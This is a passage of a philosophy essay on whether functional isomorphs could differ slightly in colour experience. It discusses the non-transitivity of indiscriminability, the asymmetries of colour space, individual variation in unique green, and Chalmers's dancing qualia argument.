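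The same reasoning fails for paint chips. Morrison (2013), in *Anti-Atomism about Color Representation*, describes a man called Jonah who compares three charcoal-grey chips. He can't tell the first from the second, or the second from the third, but he can tell the first from the third. If being unable to tell two chips apart meant having the same experience of both, his experiences of the first and third chips would be the same, and he could not tell those two apart.

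A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C, it also holds between A and C. "Weighs the same as" is transitive, while "lives next door to" is not. Since Nelson Goodman's *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), most philosophers have held that looking the same is not transitive. Many, including Michael Dummett, thought that ordinary experience makes this obvious.

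In *Phenomenal Continua and the Sorites*, published under the name Delia Graff, Fara (2001) argues that looking the same is transitive. She takes it as a truism that things which look the same share a single way of looking, and as another that when one of two matching things looks red, the other does too. Suppose thirty patches run from red to yellow. If every patch looked the same as the next, then by the second truism the thirtieth would look red, because the first does. But the thirtieth looks yellow. Fara keeps the truism and concludes that at least two neighbouring patches must look different.

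Chuard and Corry, in *Looks Non-transitive!*, reply that this conclusion about the whole series leaves her claim about transitivity unsupported. Even if one pair of neighbours looks different, three other patches, say the fifth, sixth and seventh, could still behave like Jonah's chips. All three look red, so the truism about looking red still holds. They admit in a footnote that the problem may return if "looks red" is replaced by something more exact, such as "looks exactly the colour that the first patch looks", though they think deriving a contradiction would still take further assumptions.

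The two sides also disagree about what follows from the limits of human eyesight. Fara grants that if there were an amount of change so small that people always perceived it as no change, looking the same would not be transitive. But she argues that there is no such amount, and that attempts to repair the claim that there is one make it too weak to show anything about transitivity. *Perceptual indiscriminability* defends an earlier proof by Crispin Wright against her. It argues that our powers of discrimination are finite and that, given a plausible assumption about physics, this is enough to produce a continuous series of the kind Wright's proof uses.

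Mild inversions are possible on either result. They require only that *being unable to tell* two things apart is not transitive, and Jonah's chips are a good example of that whether or not looking the same is transitive. If Fara is right, at least one of Jonah's matching pairs may look different without his being able to tell. Dave's experience could change in the same way when the surgeon flips the switch. To rule this out, one would have to add that people can always tell whether two things look the same, which is hard to combine with the transitivity of looking the same and what happened in the paint shop.

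Morrison considers combining them by saying that the first chip looks slightly different beside the third than beside the second. He objects that the experimenter can keep the lighting, the background and even the size of Jonah's pupils constant, so the tiny difference between the second and third chips would have to change how the first one looks. If changes that small always have this effect, hardly anything looks the same colour from one moment to the next.

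A more radical position would undermine the stage arithmetic itself. In *Intentionalism and intransitivity*, Deutsch (2005) uses series of colour patches to argue that *having the same phenomenal character* is not transitive. If so, neighbouring systems could have exactly the same experience at every stage even though the first and last systems had different ones. Every stage would have size zero while *D* was greater than zero, so it would no longer follow that some stage has size *D*/*n*. Chalmers could still say that ten unnoticeable steps never take anyone from red to blue, but we would know this from looking at colours, not from the arithmetic. It would also become unclear what organisational invariance means, since a series of perfectly matching neighbours could connect a silicon system to Dave without the two matching each other.

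Morrison's own solution suggests that people see a chip as charcoal *by* seeing it as darker than one thing and the same colour as another, rather than by first seeing each chip as a particular shade and then comparing the shades. He is writing about how objects look and deliberately leaves aside how experiences feel. But if the feel of a colour also consisted in relations of this kind, making every colour slightly darker would not change experience, because the relations would stay the same. This would rule out some full inversions as well as this mild one, and most people who take inverted qualia seriously would say that such an account leaves out the redness of red.

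### Small shifts and the shape of colour space

So far the only difference has been how dark the red is. A mild inversion of hue raises a further problem, because some hues don't look like mixtures of others. One shade of green looks neither bluish nor yellowish, and there are equally pure shades of red, blue and yellow. Vision scientists call these the unique hues. Every other hue looks like a mixture, as orange looks both reddish and yellowish.

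Hues can be arranged in a circle, with red opposite green and blue opposite yellow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* notes that turning the circle by 45 degrees would take pure red to orange, so the change would presumably show in a person's behaviour. A person who saw orange where others saw pure red would say that it looked yellowish. A functional isomorph of Dave must behave just as Dave does, so with the same turn he would mistakenly say that a tomato looks pure red, with no yellow in it.

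A half-turn avoids this mistake because it exchanges red with green and blue with yellow, so the pure hues stay pure. In this respect, a small inversion is harder to defend than a complete one. Suppose the circle turns by a few degrees, so that the isomorph experiences a certain leaf as very slightly bluish green. If the tinge is too faint to detect, we can't expect him to mention it. But ten such turns might add up to a noticeable tinge, and he would still insist that the leaf looked pure green. He would then be wrong about his present experience, and we could argue this without relying on a switch or on his memory of how the leaf looked before.

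A defender of mild inversions can distort the colour circle instead of rotating it. The four unique hues stay where they are, and the hues between red and yellow become a little redder. The isomorph is then right about which hues are pure, but he calls a certain orange exactly halfway between red and yellow when it looks to him slightly closer to red. Shades of grey can shift in the same way. On a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, the middle grey might move from 0.5 to 0.47 while black and white stay fixed. Nobody would find it bizarre for a rational person to make mistakes this small. The slightly darker red apple could belong to a colour space distorted in this way, so unique hues don't rule out all mild inversions.

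These and other irregularities cause more trouble for large inversions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between green and yellow. Suppose there are twelve in the first range and eight in the second (again, the figures are invented). A half-turn of the hue circle would map the twelve onto the eight, so at least two hues that Dave can tell apart would look the same to his isomorph. The isomorph would still sort them correctly but would wrongly say that they looked different, as Joe does with crimson and scarlet.

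Yellow is also most vivid when it is light, while red and blue are most vivid when they are darker. Palmer identified three inversions that avoid this difficulty. One swaps red with green, another swaps blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all three swaps. But other irregularities remain. Dark yellow turns into brown, which looks like a different colour, while dark blue is still blue. Hardin adds that red seems warm and blue cool, perhaps not just because people have learned to associate them with fire and ice.

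These facts matter to Chalmers's argument because he says inverted isomorphs don't make Joe's kind of mistake, since inversion preserves the structure of experience. If human colours can't be exchanged without disturbing that structure, he has conceded too much, and his introspection premise against fading qualia also counts against many inversions.

Shoemaker defends the possibility of inversion by imagining creatures that see only black, white and shades of grey, a range that seems easy to invert. Block says there could be creatures much like us whose colours lack the irregularities of ours, and that one such case would refute functionalism. Hilbert and Kalderon reply to both that every possible range of experienced qualities must be asymmetrical. Even if they are right, a silicon isomorph might have colours that no human has ever seen, arranged in the same irregular pattern as ours. The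 irregularities of human colour would then not rule out a difference in experience, and Chalmers would again need the dancing qualia switch to do so.

### Differences between people with normal colour vision

Small differences in colour experience appear to be common. Asked to pick out the light that looks pure green, people with normal colour vision choose wavelengths from 490 to 555 nanometres. According to *Color Comparisons and Interpersonal Variation*, this range is wide enough to overlap with the lights that some people choose as pure blue and with those that others choose as pure yellow.

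Block used data that Hurvich and colleagues collected from 50 people in 1968. Shorter wavelengths look bluer and longer ones yellower, so we can estimate how the same 503-nanometre light looks to each group.

| Light that looks pure green | Number of people | How a light of 503 nanometres looks to them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 490 nanometres | 5 | Yellowish green |
| 500 nanometres | 11 | Pure green, or very slightly yellowish |
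| 503 nanometres | 15 | Pure green |
| 507 nanometres | 12 | Pure green, or slightly bluish |
| 513 nanometres | 5 | Bluish green |
| 517 nanometres | 2 | Bluish green |

A light 15 nanometres from someone's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person. The pure greens of the people in the first and last rows are 27 nanometres apart, so the differences between these people are probably larger than most mild inversions.

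None of these people are functional isomorphs of one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the variation to differences in the lens of the eye and in the pigments that absorb light, among other things, so the same lamp sends different signals to different brains. People also describe the lamp differently. The data therefore don't count against organisational invariance. They do make it easier to believe that two people could have slightly different experiences of one apple, which some philosophers have denied makes sense at all. On what Shoemaker calls the Frege-Schlick view, we can compare a person's experience with the same person's earlier experience, but not with anybody else's. (The switch gets round this view to some extent, because it puts both colours in one head.)

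All the variation comes with differences in eyes and behaviour, but this is not evidence for Chalmers's view. The experimenters found the variation by asking people questions, and two functional isomorphs who saw slightly different greens would give the same answers. Such experiments would therefore not find a mild inversion between isomorphs even if there were one.

### Whether a world with only small inversions would be arbitrary

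Chalmers also replies that it is reasonable to expect experiences to be invertible across the board or not at all. He doesn't claim to rule out laws of nature that permit only small inversions, but he thinks such laws would be quite arbitrary.

The reply is strong against anyone who thinks that inversions are possible right up to the loophole's limit of 10*j*. That limit depends on how finely people can distinguish colours and how much of a brain surgeons can replace without raising doubts about whether the patient is still the same person. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if the laws connecting brains with experience allowed inversions up to exactly the same limit.

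A defender can claim more modestly that functional organisation determines experience almost completely and material makes a slight difference. Heavy water is an example of this pattern in nature. It is made with a form of hydrogen that has an extra neutron. Its chemistry is nearly the same as that of ordinary water, because chemistry depends mainly on electric charge and neutrons have none. But the extra mass has small effects, such as raising the boiling point from 100 °C to about 101.4 °C. Nobody thinks it arbitrary that the extra neutron changes water's properties slightly but not drastically.

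So a small effect without a large one need not be arbitrary. But while physicists can explain why mass has the effect it does, nobody has suggested why silicon would make a dark red slightly darker. Until someone does, Chalmers is right to give the idea little weight, though his reason should be that nothing supports it.

The small differences also couldn't add up to a large one across several materials. Suppose that silicon makes Dave's red 8*j* darker, and that a third material makes it 8*j* darker than silicon does. Dave and an isomorph made of the third material are then 16*j* apart. If the surgeons replace his neurons directly with the third material in ten stages, at least one stage must change his experience by 1.6*j* or more, and the dancing argument applies to that stage. So if the argument works at all, no two isomorphs that such a series of replacements can connect are more than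 10*j* apart, however many materials there are.

Chalmers says that he could accept differences of this size as too slight to be interesting. He would then have to say that functional isomorphs have *nearly* the same experiences, instead of "qualitatively identical" ones. His opponents would gain little from a silicon Dave who sees a slightly darker red, because they wanted one who feels nothing when his head throbs, or who sees blue when he looks at a tomato.
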